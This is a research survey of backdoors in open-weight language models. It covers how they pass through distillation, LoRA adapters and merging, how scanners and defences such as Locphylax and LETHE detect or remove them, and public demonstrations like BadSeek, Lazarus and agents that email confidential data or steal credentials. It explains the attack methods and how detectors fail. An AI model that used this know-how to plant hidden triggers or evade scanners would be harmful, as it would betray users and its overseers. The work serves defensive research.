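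A backdoored teacher can pass its backdoor to a student if an attacker slips triggered prompts into the distillation data, because the teacher then supplies the planted answers itself. When Sumit and colleagues put the trigger at the end of 150 of 3,000 prompts, it worked on 95–97% of test prompts in students from three model families. But Llama and Gemma students also learned the backdoor when the researchers removed the teacher and supplied the planted refusals directly, and the trigger then worked on 87–93% of test prompts. For those students, the poisoned data was enough to plant the backdoor, and a clean teacher would not have protected the user.

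A student's backdoor can differ from its teacher's. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt also responded to it in the middle on 44–89% of prompts, but their students did so on only 10–14%. Someone who knew the teacher's trigger and tested the student with it in the middle of the prompt might wrongly conclude that the student had no backdoor.

### Poisoned adapters

A LoRA adapter adds an update, BA, to the base model's weights, W. The attacker who made a malicious adapter chose every number in BA, so a user who attaches it to a clean base model gets the backdoor at full strength. Checking the base model against the developer's release won't reveal the backdoor, because it is in the adapter.

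*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026) measured how few poisoned training examples it takes to backdoor a LoRA adapter. The adapter turned a small Qwen model into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a system's instructions. The trigger, a citation of a technical standard, made the filter label an attack as harmless. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the backdoor worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was 95.7%, the same as for a clean adapter. Ten poisoned examples had no effect, and 15 gave a success rate of about 31%. A 7-billion-weight model needed fewer poisoned examples.

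The attack also worked on a Llama model and with adapters of different sizes, though the smallest adapters reached only 53% with 25 poisoned examples. Most of the Qwen adapters responded to other citations from the same series of standards but seldom to citations of standards outside that series. The Llama adapters instead responded to prompts that began with a common short word from the trigger phrase, so their backdoor would be more likely to fire by accident.

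Lelle's experiments attach one adapter at a time. With two, the model computes with

W + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂.

Averaging the adapters halves the poisoned change. Setting both λs to 1 keeps it at full size, though the other adapter may still interfere with it. The closest evidence comes from *Merge Hijacking*, whose models were all trained with LoRA. An ordinary backdoor disappeared after merging, but one designed for merging survived.

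Attackers can use the same weighting. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes an attacker who trains a heavily poisoned adapter and merges it into an existing clean one before release. The attacker can adjust the balance between the two to make the backdoor either stronger or harder to notice.

### Comparing the routes

Of these routes, attaching a poisoned adapter to a clean base model most reliably gives the user a working backdoor. Distilling from text is probably the safest, provided that the attacker cannot influence the prompts. But anyone using an open-weight teacher can also distill from its probabilities, and they have good reason to, because this often produces better students.

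| Route | What reaches the derivative | What weakens the backdoor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | A fraction of the attacker's weight change | A small λ and interference from other models | Ordinary backdoors mostly vanished and specially designed ones survived, in one study of image models and one of language models |
| Distillation from text | The teacher's written answers | Prompts without the trigger | Almost no transfer, except in one experiment with millions of number sequences |
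| Distillation from probabilities | Answers plus small shifts in the teacher's probabilities | A different base model, or a trigger whose parts are rare in the data | From almost none to 85.5%, in small models and often in single runs |
| Adapter on a clean base | The attacker's whole change | Too little poison or too small an adapter | Repeated across models and adapter sizes, but on one classification task |
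| Adapter combined with another | All or part of the change, depending on λ | Averaging and interference | Mostly indirect, from experiments on merging |

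## Finding and removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A user who suspects that a downloaded model has a backdoor can try to find it, or can assume it has one and try to remove it. Because the user doesn't know the trigger, their options depend largely on whether they have a clean model to compare with.

### What the user can compare

A user who trusts the original model can check a re-uploaded or fine-tuned version by subtracting the original's weights from that version's weights. The differences are all zero if the version is an unaltered copy. For a fine-tuned version, they are the changes made by training, and any backdoor planted during that training is somewhere among them.

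If the original developer planted the backdoor, the user has nothing clean to subtract and has to examine the base model on its own.

Many users have only a derivative, built on a base that someone else chose. They might download that base and subtract it, as they would with a suspect copy, but this fails when the derivative inherited its backdoor. Let **w** be the weights the base would have had without the attack, **d** the attacker's change and **f** the change from later fine-tuning. Then derivative minus base is

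(**w** + **d** + **f**) − (**w** + **d**) = **f**,

and the attacker's change cancels out. In the toy classifier, 1,000 steps of clean training moved the trigger's weight only from 8 to about 7.92. The subtraction gives −0.08, which looks like nothing, although the trigger works almost as well as before. Comparing behaviour fails for the same reason, because both models misbehave when the trigger is present and both behave normally when it is absent. The better a backdoor survives fine-tuning, the less this comparison reveals.

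Fine-tuning that weakens a backdoor would leave some trace of it in **f**, but the trace would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary effects of training. Watch the Weights relies on the same subtraction, so it can also miss an inherited backdoor. To find one, the user needs either an ancestor from before the attack or a method that works on a single model.

### Reading a change in the weights

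In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested subtraction in the favourable case, where the user trusts the base model. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, 1,520 times. Some versions had a backdoor that made them write code that sent its web requests to a different host when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt.

A script subtracts the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned version, works out which words the change affects most, and lists them in a one-page summary of up to 80 rows. The summary may show a backdoor's effect, though it can't show the trigger. In one summary, a row showed that the change favoured a different ending when the model was about to finish a web address. None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this. A large language model, GPT-6 Astra, then read the summary and a short brief on the purpose of the fine-tuning,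 and judged whether the fine-tuned model did anything beyond that purpose that mattered for security.

It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, it flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on that evidence. A short script with fixed rules flagged 40 of the 47 from the same pages, but raised 26 false alarms on the clean models.

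A test that runs the models did at least as well with less compute. It gives the base model and the fine-tuned version six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and lists the words to which the fine-tuned version assigns at least twice the probability that the base model does. The same language model then reads that list.

| Models flagged | From the weight summary | From the models' outputs |
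|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, full fine-tuning | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored, LoRA | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean, LoRA | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

None of the six tasks contained the trigger, but the test still worked because the backdoor had also slightly raised the probability of the attacker's host on ordinary prompts. A backdoored teacher model's probabilities can pass traces of a backdoor to a student model in a similar way. The failure on LoRA adapters may be specific to this summary, since half of it comes from a part of the last layer that these adapters did not change, which left that half empty.

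Bulut designed the page with this backdoor in mind, and it worked less well on others. The language model flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to a new destination, 6 of 15 that added a request, and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. Detection also fell from 15 of 16 models when 22% of the training data was poisoned to 11 of 16 when 4% was. The method requires dozens of clean fine-tunes for comparison, and Bulut did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

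Most of the review's alarms on a model hub would be false if one fine-tune in 1,000 had a backdoor of this kind (a made-up rate for illustration). Among 100,000 fine-tunes, the review would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored ones and about 2,200 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged models would have the backdoor. The review could still help a company that checks only a handful of models and can follow up each alarm.

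### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that needs only the suspect model. The scanner relies on their finding that models memorise the examples used to poison them. In a chat model's input, certain formatting marks come before each user message. Given only those marks, a model tends to produce text resembling the messages it was trained on. The backdoored models they tested often produced whole poisoned examples this way, including the trigger, and reproduced them more exactly than clean examples.

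The scanner first collects 510 such outputs, each generated with different settings for how the model picks its next token. It then groups outputs that share short runs of characters, takes the largest group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. This leaves a modest number of strings to search instead of every possible phrase.

Next, the scanner cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions. For each piece it computes

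score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence,

averaged over the questions, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A real trigger should lower all three terms:

- Attention is the mechanism by which a model decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, while the tokens of the question largely ignored them. The attention term measures how much the question draws on the candidate.
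- Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. A trigger that always produces the same sentence makes the output almost certain.
- The divergence term is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer once the candidate is present. A trigger that changes the answer makes the usual one very unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behavior. For backdoors with a fixed response, it checks whether a candidate makes the answers to different questions nearly identical. For backdoors that make the model write insecure code, a separate program checks the code for known security flaws, and the scanner raises an alarm if a candidate at least doubles their frequency.

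The candidate does not have to be the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though other models required a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could bring out harmful answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

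| Model | Planted behaviour | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed phrase | 5 of 6 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | Fixed phrase | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed phrase | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed phrase | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed phrase | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models, 7B and 13B | Fixed phrase | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

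Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed phrase (88%) and 5 of 6 backdoored to produce insecure code. Most failures occurred because the trigger was missing from the strings or from the final ten candidates. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. On the Llama models with a fixed phrase, it detected 83% of the backdoors. A rival scanner, BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger, detected 77%, and ICLScan, which has to know the planted behaviour in advance, detected 42%.

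Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and acknowledges that it can miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model (to prove later who made it). Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the scanner mainly suits fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. They also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by training the model on poisoned examples. Editing a few weights directly might leave little poisoned text for the model to leak.

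Triggers defined by meaning may leak less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used one setting for picking tokens, while Microsoft's scanner uses 510, so the result casts doubt on the leak as a source of evidence but does not measure the scanner's detection rate.

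The scanner may not detect a backdoor that a fine-tuned model has inherited. The main experiments test it on poisoned models that have had no clean fine-tuning since. A user's training might replace the memorized poisoned examples with the user's own data while leaving the backdoor in place, and the formatting marks would then bring out that data instead. Scanning the base model before fine-tuning avoids this problem. But the scanner's last step should miss a keyword backdoor that stays dormant until fine-tuning, like the one Gloaguen and colleagues built, because the trigger does nothing in the released model.

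### Knowing what the attacker wants

The scanner's search for candidates needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its last step tests for either identical answers or insecure code. Another behaviour would need another test, although Microsoft's team describes the scanner as needing no such knowledge. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, think that a defender has to know something about the behaviour. An instruction to answer in Spanish changes a model's behaviour much as a trigger does, so a search for any phrase with a strong effect would turn up a great many harmless ones. They therefore assume that the defender knows the attacker's goal but has no access to the training data.

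The researchers trained a few hundred backdoored models from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and tried several ways to recover the trigger. The post focuses on backdoors that switch off refusals or change the sentiment of the answers. In one test, they measured the strength of the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing. The backdoor hardly changed this strength, so the measurement was no use for detection.

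Another test attached about 12,000 tokens, one at a time, to harmful requests. In several models the planted trigger was among the most effective tokens, but so were many others, because poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In one Qwen model the real trigger ranked near the middle. An automatic search that used the model's gradients to build a phrase also found general jailbreaks, but never the planted trigger. A score based on curvature did better, recovering the trigger 42% of the time. It measures how sharply a single token disrupts the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals, so it would not directly recover a long phrase or a topic.

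A user may not need the exact trigger to reject a model. Some models with crude backdoors scored up to 7.5 points lower or 10 points higher on a test of truthfulness than models fine-tuned on clean data. But Hughes and colleagues think such oddities make these backdoors unlikely to reach a product. They also think a method that fails on crude backdoors will probably fail on more sophisticated ones.

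Triggers based on meaning, such as a date, are a separate problem because there may be no fixed string to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for internal changes that would make a model perform a known bad action, then interpreted those changes to work out the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

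Users can also watch for the backdoor while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which a simple classifier, trained without the trigger, used a model's internal activity to rank triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. Those experiments used sleeper agents built in the laboratory, and the impossibility results described earlier rule out a guarantee that detection will work on every kind of model.

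### Overwriting an unknown backdoor with a known one

Users can remove a backdoor without first finding it, but ordinary fine-tuning is unreliable, so researchers have tried to make it more targeted. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points to latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well despite the disturbance. This improved removal in the models tested and didn't require knowing the trigger.

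Huang and colleagues studied a method in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's backdoor. All the experiments used Qwen3-8B as an agent that handles files, email and bank transfers through software tools. The triggers were the user's location, network address, language or writing style, and the planted actions included deleting files and transferring money. The defender's backdoor always had a different trigger and a different action from the attacker's.

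The erasure rate of about 56% given earlier leaves out some of the 115 experiments. According to the paper's appendix, it means 56 of the 100 in which the second backdoor installed properly:

| Fate of the attacker's backdoor after the defender planted another | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognised the trigger but no longer performed the action | 19 |
| Persisted | 15 |
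| Partly survived | 10 |
| Not counted, because the defender's backdoor failed to install | 15 |

As a share of all 115 experiments, the figure is 49%. In 8 of the 19 cases counted as rerouted, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted action at least half the time. In the other 11, it did so less often or not at all. Some of the backdoors counted as erased had also been rerouted, because their triggers still set off the defender's action. The defender's actions in these experiments were harmful, but a real defender would choose a harmless one, which would make rerouting much less dangerous.

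The attacker's backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. A defender who doesn't know the type might try planting one backdoor of each type, though the attacker could have chosen a type the defender didn't think of.

Whether a backdoor survived also depended on how the attacker made the poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues rebuilt five backdoors that had survived, using examples written by a different model. The rebuilt versions worked just as well at first, but the second backdoor erased four of the five. As in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, how well a backdoor worked at release did not predict whether it would last.

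The second half of the procedure, unlearning the defender's backdoor, removed most of what was left of the attacker's backdoor. Huang and colleagues report detailed results for 40 runs. In 22, they trained the model to ignore the defender's trigger and do the user's task, and the attacker's backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of those runs. In the other 18, they trained the model to mention the trigger, decline the planted action and carry on, which removed the attacker's backdoor in 14. They note that these runs disproportionately include cases where the attacker's backdoor had not fully persisted, so some of the apparent effect of unlearning probably came from planting the second backdoor. The agents remained about as capable as before, but the original Qwen model completed only 50–69% of the tasks.

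### Several backdoors at once

An attacker can plant several backdoors in the same model so that some may remain if others are removed. Huang and colleagues planted two to four together and then added a defender's backdoor. This erased the attacker's backdoor in 28 of 78 combinations (about 36%), compared with 56% when the attacker's backdoor was planted alone. Most of the additional backdoors that survived were weakened or rerouted.

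When the defender knew none of the attacker's triggers and unlearned only a backdoor the defender had planted, the success rate of 19 of the attacker's 21 backdoors fell below 5%. In a separate test, the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers, and unlearning that backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models. So if a user learns of one trigger from a news report or an incident and removes only that backdoor, another may remain. In one model, unlearning a network-address trigger left a second backdoor, which transferred money, working 100% of the time.

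### Recognition without the action

A model can still recognise a trigger after it has stopped performing the planted action. Huang and colleagues could measure recognition and action separately because their backdoored agents mentioned the trigger before acting. In three models trained to mention the defender's trigger and decline to act on it, recognition stayed at 100% while the action almost disappeared. However, this training had deliberately taught the models to keep mentioning the trigger.

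The evidence about the attacker's trigger is more interesting but more limited. The researchers used a technique that estimates which words a model's internal state makes more likely at each layer. In one cleaned model, the technique still found words associated with the backdoor in the middle layers when the input contained the attacker's trigger, although the final answer was normal. They show only this one case, and they calibrated the technique on the backdoor's training data, which may have made such words easier to find.

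*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with backdoors that switched the output language. Many internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch, which other features controlled. A detector that reads internal activity might therefore flag a model whose backdoor no longer works.

Because the model still recognizes the trigger, the backdoor could also be easier to revive. Further fine-tuning restored the Llama backdoors, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether it would restore the actions they had removed. They did not test backdoors built to survive fine-tuning either; their attacker used only ordinary poisoning.

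### Locphylax

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, developed a more controlled version of the same idea, called Locphylax. The defender plants two known backdoors that both produce the same harmless phrase. During this training, an extra term in the loss penalises distance between the two triggers' representations in the model's last layer:

total loss = ordinary training loss + α × distance between the triggers' representations,

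where α keeps the two terms at a similar size. (The full term also draws each trigger's own examples together.) Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger tended to move into the same region, so that it too produced the harmless phrase. In Huang and colleagues' terms, Locphylax tries to reroute the unknown backdoor on purpose. The defender then trains the model to give normal answers to the two known triggers, which should correct the attacker's trigger as well.

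The main tests used sentiment classification with three models of 7 or 8 billion weights each. The trigger was a word, a phrase or a paragraph, and each figure is an average over these three.

| Attack success rate | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any defence | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| After ordinary clean fine-tuning | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| After Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

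The 4.41% in the paper's abstract is the mean of the bottom row. Accuracy on ordinary reviews never fell by more than half a percentage point. But the planted behaviour, adding one word to the start of the answer, was trivial. A trigger based on sentence structure still made a Llama model answer harmful requests 23% of the time after Locphylax.

The defender needs clean data and two further rounds of training on all the data involved. Lin and colleagues do not report how much computing time this takes. They assume that the clean data comes from the model's own training set. Someone who downloads a base model seldom has any of that training data and would have to use their own, which might not work as well.

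Locphylax also succeeded against backdoors planted by reinforcement learning and by BadEdit's direct changes to the weights. Lin and colleagues did not test it against any attack that optimises the backdoor to survive fine-tuning. An attack such as BAD-BOOM, which makes the backdoor tolerate changes to the weights, would be a harder test, because Locphylax has to change what the trigger does before it can correct that behaviour.

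### LETHE

Merging can dilute a backdoor, as the previous section described, and *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) uses this as a defence. The defender trains a LoRA adapter for a clean pretrained model on a small clean dataset, then merges the result with the suspect model. The defence also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. In one test on Llama 2, merging alone cut attack success from 100% to 12.9%, and adding the definitions reduced it to 3.1%.

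Preparing the clean model and merging it took 19–34 minutes on Llama 2, versus 153–227 minutes for full fine-tuning. By default, the defender needs clean data equal to 10% of the original training set. When data written by GPT-5 replaced the real data, attack success in the same test rose from 3.1% to 6.7%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 92.9% to 86.2%. With real data, accuracy mostly stayed about the same, but it fell from 93% to 79% in one text-generation test.

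Chen and colleagues tested eight attacks, one of which was designed to survive fine-tuning. Li, Song and colleagues introduced that attack, layerwise poisoning, in 2021. The table compares layerwise poisoning on Llama 2 with CBA, a backdoor that activates only when several trigger words are all present in different parts of the prompt.

| Attack and task | Before defence | After clean fine-tuning | After LETHE |
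|---|---|---|---|
| Layerwise poisoning, emotions | 76.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Layerwise poisoning, sentiment | 73.8% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| CBA, emotions | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |
| CBA, sentiment | 100% | 100% | 6.6% |

LETHE and clean fine-tuning were both effective against layerwise poisoning, so that attack did not produce a persistent backdoor in these tests. CBA is the better test of LETHE because it survived clean fine-tuning completely, even though its designers did not optimise it for that. The eight attacks tested did not include P-Trojan, BAD-BOOM or PersistBD.

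An attacker who expects a merge can prepare for it. Chen and colleagues simulated an attacker who trained a clean model and subtracted it from the backdoored one before release, to cancel out the clean model the defender would later add. The attack success rate after LETHE was 15.3% according to their results table, but 8.59% according to the text. Another simulated attacker, who adapted to the dictionary definitions, reached 13.5%. Chen and colleagues did not test LETHE against the attack in *Merge Hijacking*, which would be a more demanding test.

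The larger obstacle for inherited backdoors is that LETHE assumes the attacker tampered only with the fine-tuning. In the situation Chen and colleagues have in mind, a user gives a pretrained model to an outside company for fine-tuning and gets a backdoored version back, so the user still has the clean original. If the backdoor was already in the original, the defender's supposedly clean model has it too. Write **f** for the outside company's change, **g** for the defender's, and t for the defender's share of the merge. With simple averaging, the merged weights are

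(1 − t)(**w** + **d** + **f**) + t(**w** + **d** + **g**) = **w** + **d** + (1 − t)**f** + t**g**.

The attacker's change **d** remains at full size whatever the value of t. LETHE's default method interpolates along a curve instead of a straight line, but for two models this similar the result is nearly the same. Like any clean fine-tuning, the training on clean data, **g**, might still weaken the backdoor, but the merge does not dilute it. To dilute it, the user would need a model from before the attack that is similar enough to merge, and there may not be one.

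## Open models backdoored as public demonstrations

Outside academic research, some engineers and security firms have planted backdoors in well-known open-weight models and published the results to show how cheaply it can be done and how easily the altered model passes for the original. Hardly any of their accounts describe fine-tuning the altered model on clean data, which is what a company would do next.

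### A false fact under a familiar name

In 2023 the company Mithril Security altered one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, and called the result PoisonGPT. The change hardly affected the model's benchmark scores. Mithril uploaded PoisonGPT to a public hub under a name almost identical to the original developer's, so a user who misread the name would get the altered model.

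Benchmarks are a poor check for such a narrow edit. Even if a test of 10,000 questions included the altered fact, the wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada cites PoisonGPT as a sign that such attacks have "already happened in the wild". This is an overstatement, because PoisonGPT was a demonstration.

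PoisonGPT barely counts as a backdoor, with the subject of the question as its trigger. The false fact might well survive fine-tuning, since clean training erased few newly taught facts from Llama. However, a fact edited into the weights may not last as well as one learned from examples.

### One layer, or a few neurons

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes BadSeek, a backdoored version of the Alibaba coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. BadSeek adds a malicious script whenever it writes a web page. When used to filter phishing emails, it rates any email from the attacker's domain as safe. A developer who publishes as sshh12 trained it in 30 minutes on one GPU, with fewer than 100 examples, none of which contained malicious code.

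The developer changed only the first layer. Let L be the original first layer, x an innocent system prompt, and x* a version of that prompt with a malicious instruction. Training adjusts a new first layer L′ to minimise

distance(L′(x), L(x*)).

The later layers then receive roughly the same input as if the instruction had been in the prompt, and the model follows the instruction.

The developer put the weights on Hugging Face and ran a public demo until March 2025. The post describes BadSeek as nearly identical to the original model but gives no benchmark scores. Users could expose the backdoor by asking the model what its instructions were, although the developer thinks an attacker could easily train it to hide them. Anyone who asked for a web page and read the code could also find the script. A real attacker would probably limit the behaviour to one system prompt, which the developer considers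 trivial.

Microsoft demonstrated an even smaller change, called Lazarus, in November 2026. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers altered fewer than ten rarely active neurons in the model, without retraining it. The altered neurons detect a trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. In one example, a change of date during a routine task made an agent download and run the attacker's code. The agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations, and Microsoft has not seen real attackers use the technique.

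The security firm Synacktiv has similarly set out to put a reliable backdoor in a model of 7 to 12 billion weights with as few changes as possible.

### Insecure code for under $100

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear planted a vulnerability in an open-weight model in about an hour, for less than $100. *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026) describes her as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, a security company. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) gives the same cost and time.

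Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account, in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*. Paxton-Fear first trained a model to write code in a different style, and it kept that style even when told to return to the old one. She then used ten training examples to make a model write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the machine. The flaw appeared in answers to new prompts and in unfamiliar subject areas. She found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones.

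In Lelle's adapter experiments, ten poisoned examples had no effect, but Lelle mixed them with 546 clean ones, while Antipov mentions no clean examples. Antipov also mentions no trigger. If the model regularly wrote the flaw into its code whatever the prompt, it had no backdoor in the sense used here, and an ordinary security scan of its code would have had many chances to find the flaw. Training a model to misbehave only in chosen circumstances takes more care, because the model must also learn to behave normally the rest of the time.

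Mada, of the security company AISLE, backdoored five models with 8 to 117 billion weights from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, including the widely used gpt-oss-120b. When asked to fix a bug, the models added a harmless marker line if the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each model needed a single LoRA training run, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

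All five models added the marker to all 613 fixes to kernel code and to none of the 328 fixes to other code, some of which came from the kernels of other operating systems. Zero in 328 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. Most of the kernel prompts involved four files that were not in the training data, so the models had learned to recognise kernel code in general. But the two examples that Mada prints are short functions that seem to have been written for the exercise, and real kernel files might be a harder test.

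These costs cover computing, but not labour or the cost of persuading people to download the model. Mada drew the training data from a pool of about 10,000 examples, some of them real fixes from AISLE's own benchmark.

### Agents that leak data

Several demonstrations used agents and planted a harmful action rather than harmful text. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, trained a LoRA adapter for a very small Qwen model on about 200 synthetic examples. The model plays an assistant at a drug company. When a conversation contains confidential research data, the model emails the data to an outside address and then gives a helpful answer that does not mention the email. The trigger is the conversation's topic, not a fixed phrase. The public can try the model in a web browser, with an email tool that sends nothing.

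Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running AI models, reproduced this with about six minutes of training on one consumer graphics card. The backdoored model behaved normally on two ordinary prompts and leaked data on two confidential ones, while the original model behaved normally on all four. The test shows that the attack works, but four prompts are too few to measure how often it works or misfires.

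Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a slightly larger Qwen model that responds to an everyday office request by looking for credentials to steal. The team merged the adapter into the model's weights, so a user would see a normal checkpoint with no separate adapter file. The model worked without changes to existing agent software. slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* reports that a similar demonstration by ProjectDiscovery, another security company, cost less than $50.

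| Demonstration | Model | Planted behaviour | Reported time or cost | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadSeek | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Malicious script in web pages | 30 minutes on one GPU | Sample outputs and downloadable weights |
| Paxton-Fear | Open-weight model, unnamed in Antipov | Code that lets an attacker run commands | About an hour, under $100 | Description of results, without success rates |
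| Mada | Five models, 8B to 117B | Harmless marker in Linux kernel code | 14 minutes to a few hours per model, about $30 | Results on 941 prompts |
| Kaplan | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Emails confidential data to an outsider | Minutes on a desktop computer | Code, live demo and Red Hat's reproduction |
| Chaos Labs | Qwen3 0.6B | Steals credentials | One day | A few sample conversations |
| ProjectDiscovery | A 7B model | Steals credentials | Under $50 | A run in a coding agent |

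Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, two days after its post on Lazarus. The study discusses two ways an attacker could make such an agent run malicious code, by poisoning a dataset or by poisoning a checkpoint. Only a backdoor from a poisoned checkpoint is inherited. A company that fine-tunes a clean model on a poisoned dataset plants the backdoor itself in the last stage of training, so no later training can weaken it. Fine-tuning a poisoned checkpoint may weaken its backdoor, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' experiments with a simulated developer.

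### Which checks would have caught them

The checks these models passed mostly tested ordinary performance. PoisonGPT kept its benchmark scores, and Mada's models fixed the bug correctly every time, so a reviewer would have missed the marker by checking only whether the fix worked, but would have seen it by reading every line. BadSeek's developer argues, however, that malicious code can do harm when a programmer runs it before review, and that the change could be as small as one wrong letter in a software package's name. Bulut's review of weight changes also missed backdoors that small.

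Comparison with the original is a stronger check, because a user can find a change suspicious without understanding it. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* plots the difference between BadSeek and a normal model to show that nobody can tell from it what changed. Yet BadSeek differs from Qwen only in its first layer, while ordinary full fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model. Pogorelec reports that Lazarus leaves a similar clue, with large changes to a small number of weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) adds that advanced AI agents can spot such edits, though Microsoft's researchers caution that reliable detection requires the unmodified weights.

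Security writers draw different lessons from these demonstrations. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) emphasises that analysts can work out what an ordinary program does from its compiled file, but not what a model does from its weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* answers that the real problem is integrity, and that users need records of a model's lineage, training that others can reproduce, and files in which tampering can be detected. Semgrep also calls for records of origin, so the two positions are closer than flyingpenguin's title suggests. Kaplan objects that such records show who released a model, not what it does. They would have exposed PoisonGPT and would expose a Lazarus edit made after release. Against a dishonest developer, reproducible training would help more than a signature, but few developers release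 enough data and code for anyone to repeat the training.

Most of these demonstrations come from companies that sell security products, or from people who work for them. AISLE offers a security platform that runs on customers' own models, Kaplan's company monitors what agents do on users' computers, and Red Hat's post recommends Red Hat's software. Their commercial interest is little reason to doubt the low costs, since Kaplan published the code and Red Hat got it to work. Claims that these backdoors are very hard to detect call for more caution. Mada, Kaplan and Chaos Labs report no tests with a backdoor scanner such as Microsoft's, so they have shown only that their models pass weak checks.

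### Would a fine-tuned model inherit them?

Semgrep asks how anyone would recognise behaviour that a model had inherited from the models it was built on, and compares the problem to one that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. Thompson imagined a compiler (a program that turns source code into a working program) that secretly adds a backdoor to the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself. The backdoor passes from one version to the next without appearing in their source code. Similarly, a user can't find an inherited backdoor by checking their own training data. But Thompson's compiler actively inserts its backdoor into each new version, whereas nothing in a user's fine-tuning is designed to preserve a backdoor in the weights.

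The posts on BadSeek and those by Mada, Kaplan and Chaos Labs don't report any clean fine-tuning of the finished models, and Antipov doesn't report any for Paxton-Fear's model. Mada, Kaplan and Chaos Labs all used LoRA, which tended to produce less durable backdoors in controlled experiments on Llama. Many customers who fine-tune these models might therefore partly remove the backdoors without knowing it.

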